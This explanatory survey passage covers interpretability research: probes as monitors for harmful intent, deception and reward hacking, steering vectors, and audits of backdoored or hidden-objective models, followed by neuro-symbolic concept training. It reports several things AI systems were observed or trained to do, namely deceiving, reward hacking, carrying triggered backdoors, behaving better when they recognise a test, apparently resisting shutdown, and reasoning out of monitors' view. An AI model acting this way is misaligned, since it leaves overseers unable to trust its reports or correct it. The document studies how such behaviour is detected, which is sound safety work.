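If every capable system ended up with the same concepts, concepts without names would be only a temporary problem. Three hypotheses predict some form of this convergence. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable, even between images and text, because all of them model the same reality. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds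 that the world favours certain summaries, such as "tree", so very different minds will find them.

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that networks converge on human concepts. It learned without human games, whereas the networks in *Zoom In* learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. But a successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept, and the grandmasters' initial failures suggest that the overlap is incomplete.

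For modular addition, the answer depends on the level of detail. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some networks use a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of a clock face, because their average is the centre, so the network needs another circle to determine the answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network nevertheless use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several partial clues. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic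 Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images. These architectures do converge, but on a task with exact rules, where far fewer solutions work than in language.

Huh and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models rose with the language models' ability, but only to about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Shared training data can also make models alike. Gupta and colleagues point to work showing that correlations in text can produce circular arrangements, so several models may arrange weekdays in a circle simply because they learned from similar text.

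Two models can share a meaning for a word that people don't. "Lack" means something like "brief" to both Gemma and Gemini, but not to English speakers. Both models come from Google, so this is weak evidence about unrelated models. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen once systems surpass people, since nobody yet has the concepts behind superhuman abilities.

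Interpretability can succeed without full convergence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. For this, people must be able to learn a network's concepts, but they don't need to have them already. Work on modular addition supports the conjecture, and the AlphaZero study gives it some support in a much harder domain.

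### Whether readable concepts are enough for safety

Safety researchers can reasonably ignore nameless concepts if they want to know whether a model represents a particular known danger and they have a tested unit that tracks it reliably. People define harms such as deception or theft in human terms, so a researcher may need only the units that track those terms.

A list of readable concepts can't show whether anything else influenced the model, or that the unreadable concepts were harmless. Even plain text can hide such an influence, since a person who read a request for "a lack answer" would not recognise it as an instruction to be brief. Readable concepts can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Someone who saw only the circle of months might try to prevent a calendar calculation by changing the circle at the final token, where the model has already worked out the sum by other means.

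Prediction is a better test of whether people understand a concept than having a name for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, in that someone who understands a set of observations can reproduce them, or predict new ones, from a shorter description. Someone who understands a concept can therefore predict which new inputs will activate it, which similar inputs won't, and what will happen if it is changed. The rotation formula passes this test even though its units have no names. A new word that reliably controls a model fails if its users can't predict which responses it will produce.

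The grandmasters fall somewhere in between. They chose AlphaZero's move in nearly half the new puzzles, but every puzzle they saw illustrated one of the concepts. To show that they understood a concept, they would also have to recognise positions where it doesn't apply, including ones that look like the examples they studied.

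## Effects of misread concepts on monitoring, steering and auditing

Companies and researchers already use named directions and units to monitor models, change their behaviour and search them for hidden problems. If a name is wrong, a monitor that relies on it misses cases or raises false alarms, and an intervention changes something other than what its user intended. Unlike description scores, practical tasks also let researchers test whether a method that doesn't involve interpreting the model does the same job better.

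### Detectors that track the topic

A monitor computes a score from a model's activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score usually comes from a probe trained on labelled examples, which can learn anything that separates them. Suppose activations contain a direction i when the user intends harm and a perpendicular direction t when the text is about weapons. In the training data, every harmful request is about weapons and no harmless one is. The average activation is then i + t for harmful requests and zero for harmless ones, so a probe built from the difference between the averages reads along i + t:

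| Request | Harmful intent | Weapons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about weapons | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| History question about weapons | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful request about fraud | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request for a recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe is perfect on its training data, but no threshold can separate the history question from the request about fraud.

Probes for truth have failed in a similar way. Levinstein and Herrmann took probes trained on simple statements and tested them on negated ones. A negated statement has almost the same words and topic as the original but the opposite truth value. A probe that tracked truth should therefore have reversed its answer, but the probes did not reliably do so.

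Deception probes have done better under changed conditions. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple examples of honest and deceptive text, then tested them in more realistic settings, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, their best probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a defence. At that threshold, if 100 of a million chats were deceptive, the monitor would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which fewer than 1% would be real.

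Such a test can also mislead if its examples cover only some kinds of deception. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and others at Google DeepMind warn that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". That detector would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception.

### Autoencoder probes against ordinary ones

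A detector that uses only a few clean concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) seemed less likely to pick up accidental correlations than a probe that uses every dimension. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this idea by detecting harmful intent from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

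The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included harmless prompts that look toxic and harmful prompts disguised in ways that the training set didn't contain. In other test prompts, an added instruction made a harmful-looking text innocuous, for instance by asking only for synonyms. A probe that tracked alarming vocabulary should have done badly on this test set.

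The linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Detectors that combined five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, carried over less well to unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data helped but did not close the gap.

SAEs did help to clean the data. Their latents showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

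Researchers disagree about what the experiment shows about the meaning of the latents. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts, or that it has one that the SAE failed to learn. Marks objects that even a perfect decomposition into understandable latents might not produce detectors that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from using few concepts, a question that isn't specific to SAEs.

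A commenter in the same discussion suggested that a latent might accurately track the model's own concept of harmful intent, which matches the benchmark's definition in nearly every case. Such a latent would be the right one for predicting when the model refuses, but slightly wrong for detecting what people mean by harm. The experiment can't distinguish it from a bad latent because it scored the latents only against human labels. Testing how well they predict the model's refusals would be a better way to check whether they capture its concepts.

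The negative result holds more widely. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods across many data sets, including when data were scarce or mislabelled. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual data sets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression in every condition. Adding them to a pool of other methods gave no consistent gain. Simple methods could also find the kind of spurious correlation that SAEs had found in their one success at DeepMind. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* concludes that reconstruction error, which designers of SAEs had spent years reducing, may be a poor measure of how useful an SAE is.

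Absorption is another reason to expect a monitor that reads a single latent to miss cases, because the latent can fail to activate when its concept is present.

### Detectors made from neurons

Neurons have given better results, though the amount of labelled data used to select them varies. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to choose neurons from many layers and combines them into a detector of harmful content. The detector outperforms the leading open-source guard models, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. It also generalises better to benchmarks it wasn't trained on. This is good evidence that the information needed to detect harmful content is present inside the model, but it doesn't show whether the neurons' names are accurate, because the detector's neurons are chosen using labelled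 examples rather than names.

Shone and Dunlap tested the names more directly in the second part of their study. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and the words its output promotes. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions are informative enough to find a useful detector, but a user who has labels should still train a classifier.

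Some monitors look for behaviour that is harder to recognise in text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Probes can detect the signal with little enough compute for use at scale. A detector can work even if the model doesn't know it is reward hacking, as the title claims it does. The signal could arise because the model represents its own behaviour as cheating, or because it represents something that makes cheating possible, such as a visible answer key. A probe could detect reward hacking in either case, but in the second it would also flag an honest model that can see an answer key.

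### How steering works

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the user adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α suppresses the concept instead of promoting it. The vector can be the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, the product of training, or the output vector of a neuron. With an SAE, users often clamp a latent, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value f* instead of its actual value f:

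h′ = h + (f* − f)d

where d is the latent's decoder direction. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* recounts an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers clamped a latent named "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activation. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model had answered "Walk" and now answered "Walk across the bridge".

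Anthropic's researchers have used steering results to check latents' names as well as to control the model. If turning up a latent changes the output in the way its name suggests, that is evidence for the name. This check is useful because automated descriptions usually cover only what activates a latent.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A direction that detects a concept perfectly can still be the wrong direction to add when steering. Suppose a layer has two numbers, h = (c + n, n), where c is the strength of deception and n is the formality of the text. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes (c + n) − n = c, so it detects deception exactly, using the second number to cancel formality. But deception changes only the first number. Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises c by 2 and lowers n by 1, so the steered model also becomes less formal. If deception and formality are unrelated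 in the examples, the difference between the average activations on deceptive and honest text is (1, 0), and adding that changes only deception.

In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues studied 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters that had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Anthropic had earlier shown that simple probes, built from a few questions and answers about misbehaviour, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues tried steering along a direction built from the same kind of questions, but it worked no better than random directions at switching the behaviour off. A direction built from the trigger worked better, though a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The team also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

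Changing a steering vector's strength, α, can also cause unrelated effects. Later layers are non-linear, so doubling α needn't double the effect, and Hewitt showed that one vector can even steer towards different tasks at different strengths. A name based on tests at one strength therefore describes only part of what the vector does. Hewitt sees no reason to consider these vectors less natural than SAE directions or differences between averages just because they were trained. Trained vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt advises expecting complicated responses to any intervention and relying on strong evaluations.

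### Steering benchmarks

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests at scale whether a name predicts a steering effect. Its concepts come from published descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (a), relevance to the user's instruction (b) and fluency (c), and the score is the harmonic mean:

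score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so steering so hard that the model can only repeat the concept has no benefit. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and the SAEs were not competitive. This result counts heavily against the SAEs because the concepts came from their latents' own names.

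Part of the problem was the choice of latents. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored latents separately for how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few latents scored highly on both. Excluding latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods. Many latents that had looked useless for steering may therefore have had names that accurately described what activates them, but that people wrongly assumed also described their effects.

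*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the results depended on the layer, the strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The paper concludes that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses, and that the field should prioritize predicting and controlling outputs over interpreting representations. The results suggest that a few successful examples are weak evidence about how other latents will behave. They don't show that Anthropic's original demonstrations were wrong, because the study used a smaller model and different SAEs.

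The most recent comparison is more favourable to units that were not trained for steering. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. They selected the neurons partly by each neuron's contribution to the output, which fits the finding of Arad and colleagues.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

An audit is harder than monitoring because the auditor may not know what to look for. To study auditing, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask others to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. This was one of the best results for SAEs, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds training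 documents by meaning, also worked well. Latents can therefore provide useful leads in an audit, but this result doesn't show that they are necessary.

An earlier success was similarly reassessed. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender went together. They removed the classifier's reliance on gender by switching off latents that people judged to be about gender. This depends on the latents being named correctly, since switching off the wrong ones would remove the wrong information. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it had seemed but still defends the principle, because the method needed no labelled data that separated gender from profession. A critic in the discussion replied that researchers who put as much effort into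 creating such data would seldom face the problem.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a more practical example, an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%, so the original zero could not be trusted. SAEs did no better than this simple form of steering. How to interpret the 8% depends on what the vector represents. If it also contained something like general caution, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

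Newer methods describe a whole activation in sentences instead of naming single units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to turn an activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, auditing agents that could read these descriptions outperformed agents that could not, sometimes without seeing the training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so.

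Training rewards the two models only for reconstructing the activation, so the text need not be true in the ordinary sense of its words. As with "a lack answer", two models could come to share a meaning that a human reader doesn't. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. The benchmark results are good evidence that the descriptions are often informative, but an auditor still needs an independent check for any particular sentence.

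Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original. They studied three kinds of alteration: backdoors, emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly) and subliminal learning (in which a model acquires a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output). They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built methods that detect that behaviour from the weights. Further training had mostly reused functions the neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons are useful for the altered model too. But the method requires the original model, which an auditor doesn't always have.

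They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. People had taken the models' low scores on a test as a sign that the knowledge was gone. Most of the training methods appeared to hide it instead, and the neurons helped to show how. The misread concept in this case was "forgotten", and people misread it because they relied on a behavioural score.

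Some investigations need no access to the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown in an experiment, the DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. But this method depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters, and newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

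### Three views of the field's prospects

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, conclude from this record that the field should receive fewer resources and that safety plans should assume full mechanistic understanding won't be achieved. They argue that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the detail, including the rare cases where safety problems often arise. They also cite a DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task, and those components became less effective when the format of the question changed slightly.

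The compression argument is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against answers to narrow questions, since the circuit for subject-verb agreement needed only about 200 neurons. The critics prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them, for example, to make models more honest. But someone still has to establish that a pattern represents honesty, so this method is open to the same naming errors. The critics also judged the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" before the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

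*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends partial tools. Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only where the simple ones fail. They regret spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, which taught them little about whether the SAEs were useful. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction, from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

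Critics replied that scientists rarely know in advance what a discovery will be good for, and that a field that pursues small improvements may never solve the main problem. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should pursue open-ended work, but think too many already prefer it. A task can also be a poor substitute for the problem it represents, as with the lie detector that catches only admissions. Testing on tasks therefore reduces dependence on the names researchers give to parts of the network, but makes the labels in the test set more important. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

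Others still expect much fuller understanding. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. Cammarata argues that the field's disappointments came largely from studying a second network, such as an SAE, because researchers wrongly believed that the original was tangled. If the original network's neurons are readable, the poor record of SAEs is weak evidence about what studying those neurons directly could achieve.

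Marks doubts that interpretability must reach that point to be valuable, and argues that if it will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already. The neuron results suggest that such versions are useful for steering and auditing, but less clearly for detection.

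## Training methods that give concepts their intended meaning

If a network hasn't learned to separate the concept someone needs from similar ones, the training has to change, because renaming the unit that best matches the concept won't help. Most of the evidence on how to change the training comes from small models with named concepts, where researchers can compare each learned concept with the true one.

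### Labels and prototypes

The most direct method is to label the concepts in some training images and penalise the model for predicting them incorrectly. In the driving example, 27 remappings of "red light" and "pedestrian" fit the stop-or-go labels. If annotators also label pedestrians in images of all four situations, only four remappings remain, and all of them get "pedestrian" right. The model may still get the red light wrong when a pedestrian is present, since the car has to stop either way. A designer who can label only one concept should therefore choose the one where errors would do the most harm.

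*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* warns that a flexible extractor can fit every labeled combination of concepts and still be wrong about the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, which could mean more than a million for BDD-OIA, the dashcam data set. Labels also don't prevent leakage.

Prototypes need far fewer labels. The designer picks a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network converts them to vectors and averages them into one prototype per concept. A new input then gets the concept k with probability

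p(k | x) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

where dₖ is the distance from the input's vector to prototype k. With two prototypes at distances 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88. Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that if the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example per concept can rule out as many deterministic shortcuts as full concept labels. That is a strong assumption for street scenes, where images might cluster by lighting or weather instead. In the overview's comparison, labels and prototypes both removed all shortcuts in digit addition and in two data sets of geometric shapes, but not in BDD-OIA.

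### More tasks and stricter rules

A designer can also label more consequences of the concepts. The two sums "45 gives 9" and "32 gives 5" allow 60 ways of reading the digits. Further questions about the same two pairs of images rule out many of them:

| What the model has to predict | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sum and the product | 4 |
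| All three | 1 |

Swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product, so three wrong readings fit both tasks, although *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* says that only the intended reading does. The comparison rules out the wrong readings because it depends on the order of the digits. An extra task with the same symmetry as the first adds little, however many labels it has, so a useful one has to treat the confused concepts differently.

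A stricter rule can sometimes give concepts their intended meaning without new labels. For example, if the rule says that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, a model that reports a green light can no longer report a pedestrian as a red light. This works only if the training data include scenes with both a green light and a pedestrian, and someone knows which constraint to add. A stricter rule can't help with addition, because changing the rule would change the sum.

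### Why reconstruction can't detect a swap

When labels aren't available, designers can require the concepts to preserve information about the input. One way is reconstruction, in which a second network, the decoder, redraws the input from its concepts. Suppose an image has a single pixel, which is 0 for a 3 and 1 for a 5. If the extractor assigns the concept 4 to both digits, the decoder has to draw the same image for both. Its best output is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

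If the extractor swaps the two digits, the decoder can learn to draw a 5 when the concept is "3" and a 3 when it is "5". The error is then zero, as it would be with the correct names. More generally, if a remapping α can be undone, and D is the decoder for the correct concepts, then the decoder

D′(c) = D(α⁻¹(c))

draws exactly the same pictures from the remapped ones. The decoder learns what each concept looks like from the extractor's own output, so nothing ties the picture of a 5 to the name "5". A designer could supply that link by showing the decoder a labelled 5, but that is a concept label again.

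A model can still merge distinct concepts into one if the decoder receives anything besides the concepts. To reproduce handwritten digits accurately, the decoder needs details such as slant and stroke width, and the extra units that supply these details can also supply the digit's identity. Street scenes are even harder to reconstruct because redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background.

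Contrastive learning does not need a decoder. The designer makes altered copies of each image, for example by shifting it slightly, and trains the extractor to give the copies the same concepts and other images different ones. This also discourages mergers, though without a formal guarantee. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning, so turning digits upside down would not work, because a 6 would become a 9.

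A less demanding method is to add an entropy term, which rewards the extractor for using all the concept combinations equally often across a batch of images. If the four driving situations are equally common, the correct extractor's outputs have an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for an extractor that reports every hazard as a red light. An extractor that swaps the two concepts also gets 2 bits, so the term can't distinguish it from the correct one. On real roads, pedestrians are much rarer than empty streets, so the term could reward the extractor for reporting people who aren't there.

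Smoothing stops the extractor from being nearly certain of any one combination. This rules out deterministic shortcuts but not mixtures of them. Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction, which requires the concepts to carry as much information as possible.

Processing each object separately, as in the digit example, also lets labels from one combination carry over to others. But for street scenes, this requires an object detector, and it can't prevent consistent errors such as swapping every 0 and 1.

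None of these methods can favour the intended names with a penalty that depends only on which images get the same concept, and not on what the concept is called. The methods also work less well when the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts, as the experiments on joint shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* showed.

### Why independent concepts hide the doubt

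If the remaining ambiguity is unavoidable, the model's output can at least indicate it. Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this because they assume the concepts are independent given the input, which makes the probabilities much easier to compute.

The exclusive-or task, where the label is 1 if two handwritten digits differ, shows the problem. As before, swapping 0 and 1 fits the labels as well as the correct reading does. For an image of "01", an honest model would therefore give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. If the digits are independent, then

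p(label is 1) = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Setting both p₁ and p₂ to 0.5 expresses the uncertainty about each digit, but it also gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each, so the correct label gets a probability of only 0.5. Even with p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.9, the label's probability is only 0.82. It reaches 1 only when one digit is certainly 0 and the other certainly 1, so training on labels forces the model to put all its probability on one reading.

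van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that training biases such models towards overconfidence. Faronius and Dos Martires doubted that this mattered in typical settings. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the problem used to support those doubts had no shortcuts, and tested the exclusive-or task instead. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, and 11 of them had swapped the digits, about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

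They then let the network assign a probability to each of the four pairs of digits as a whole. Trained with a loss that rewarded spreading probability over every pair consistent with the label, the network learned to assign a probability of 0.5 to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The loss matters as well as the architecture, because flexible models also tend to commit to one answer under ordinary training.

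### Ensembles that disagree on purpose

An ensemble can represent the same uncertainty even if each of its members assumes independence. Suppose one extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian". Either one leads to the correct decision to stop. Averaging their predictions gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each, while the decision to stop remains certain. If both extractors recognise green lights correctly, the average keeps its high confidence for those.

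Ordinary training might produce several extractors with the same shortcut, so Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train the members one after another and reward disagreement. Each new member maximises

fit to the labels + γ₁ × KL(member ‖ ensemble average) + γ₂ × H(member)

where KL measures how far the member's concept probabilities are from the average, H is their entropy, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights of the two terms. The fit to the labels limits the disagreement. If the labels determine a concept, a member can't change it without getting labels wrong.

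Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right half the time has an error of 40%. In MNIST-Half, a digit task where the training sums determine only the meaning of 0, bears lowered the concept calibration error of DeepProbLog from 69% to 37%, while an ordinary ensemble lowered it only to 64%. Bears was also appropriately uncertain about every digit except 0. On BDD-OIA, it lowered the error over all concepts together from 84% to 58%, which still leaves the model badly overconfident.

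This uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed. In a task with coloured shapes, people labelled the objects whose predicted concepts were most uncertain. With bears, 50 labels raised concept accuracy above 90%. Choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own confidence worked no better than choosing them at random, and accuracy levelled off at around 75% with both methods.

Training time grows with the number of members, though five to ten were enough in these experiments. The weight on disagreement also needs to be chosen carefully, since label accuracy fell to 68% when Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tried an aggressive setting on another digit task. Low uncertainty is weaker evidence than high uncertainty, because all the members may have learned the same shortcut.

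### One model that fills in concepts step by step

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduced NeSyDM, which represents this uncertainty with a single model. It uses masked diffusion, which starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually. In the exclusive-or task, the model can first read one digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, then read the other as the opposite value. The result is (0, 1) or (1, 0), each half the time. Because the concepts are independent within each step, though not over the whole process, the model can still use the efficient methods that rely on independence.

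Training combines three terms. The model has to recover hidden concepts from a guess that fits the label, predict the label when some concepts are still hidden, and keep its guesses spread over the possible concepts. The table compares it with DeepProbLog alone and with bears:

| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | bears | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 43% | 43% | 71% |
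| MNIST-Half, calibration error | 69% | 37% | 5% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, calibration error | 81% | 29% | 3% |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| BDD-OIA, calibration error | 39% | 16% | 19% |

The digit results are for the better-calibrated of two versions of NeSyDM. This version spreads its guesses only over concepts that fit the label, which requires a compact form of the rule that isn't always available. The other version had a calibration error of 38% on MNIST-Half, no better than bears. On driving data, the only realistic task of the three, bears was slightly better calibrated than NeSyDM. The driving figures use a different measure from the 84% and 58% above.

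A model's concepts can be well calibrated but mostly wrong. On MNIST-Even-Odd, NeSyDM's concepts were wrong 80% of the time, and its label accuracy on unfamiliar pairs of digits was close to zero. Its calibration error was low because its confidence in those concepts was also low, so a user would know not to rely on them.

If the designer already knows which concepts the rule confuses, a simpler way to get the same result is to average an ordinary model's output over all the relabellings of the concepts that leave the label unchanged, as Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf do. For example, if a rule treats 3, 4 and 5 alike and the model assigns 99% probability to 3, the average assigns about a third to each digit. On such a task, this lowered the calibration error for the confusable digits from 0.59 to 0.01, compared with 0.10 for bears and 0.02 for NeSyDM after ten times as much training. But the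 averaging discards whatever the network learned about how 3, 4 and 5 differ, including anything correct.

### Training for sparse weights

There is no list of true concepts to label for language models, so designers have mostly tried to make the concepts the models learn easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by removing most of a model's connections. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remained. Because each neuron then has only a few connections, a concept can't easily spread across many neurons.

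They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it well with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive or negative activation depending on the mark's type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

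In another circuit, the connections show where a unit's name stops being accurate. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using a unit that represents nesting depth. But it computes this "depth" by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens and only 0.05 among 40. The name "nesting depth" therefore fits short lists better than long ones. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

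Some units still had several meanings outside the tasks, and concepts in the more complex circuits were often spread over several units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and that making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both ability and interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the ability of frontier models.

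They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark type in the sparse model and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results from a four-layer model, but a sparse copy that covers only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, might be practical to train.

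Designers can also make the activations sparse. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes codebook features, which force a language model to build each hidden state from a few vectors in a learned codebook. Unlike a sparse autoencoder added later, the codebook is part of the model, so the model has to compute with those vectors. People still have to work out what each vector means.

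### Language models with concept layers

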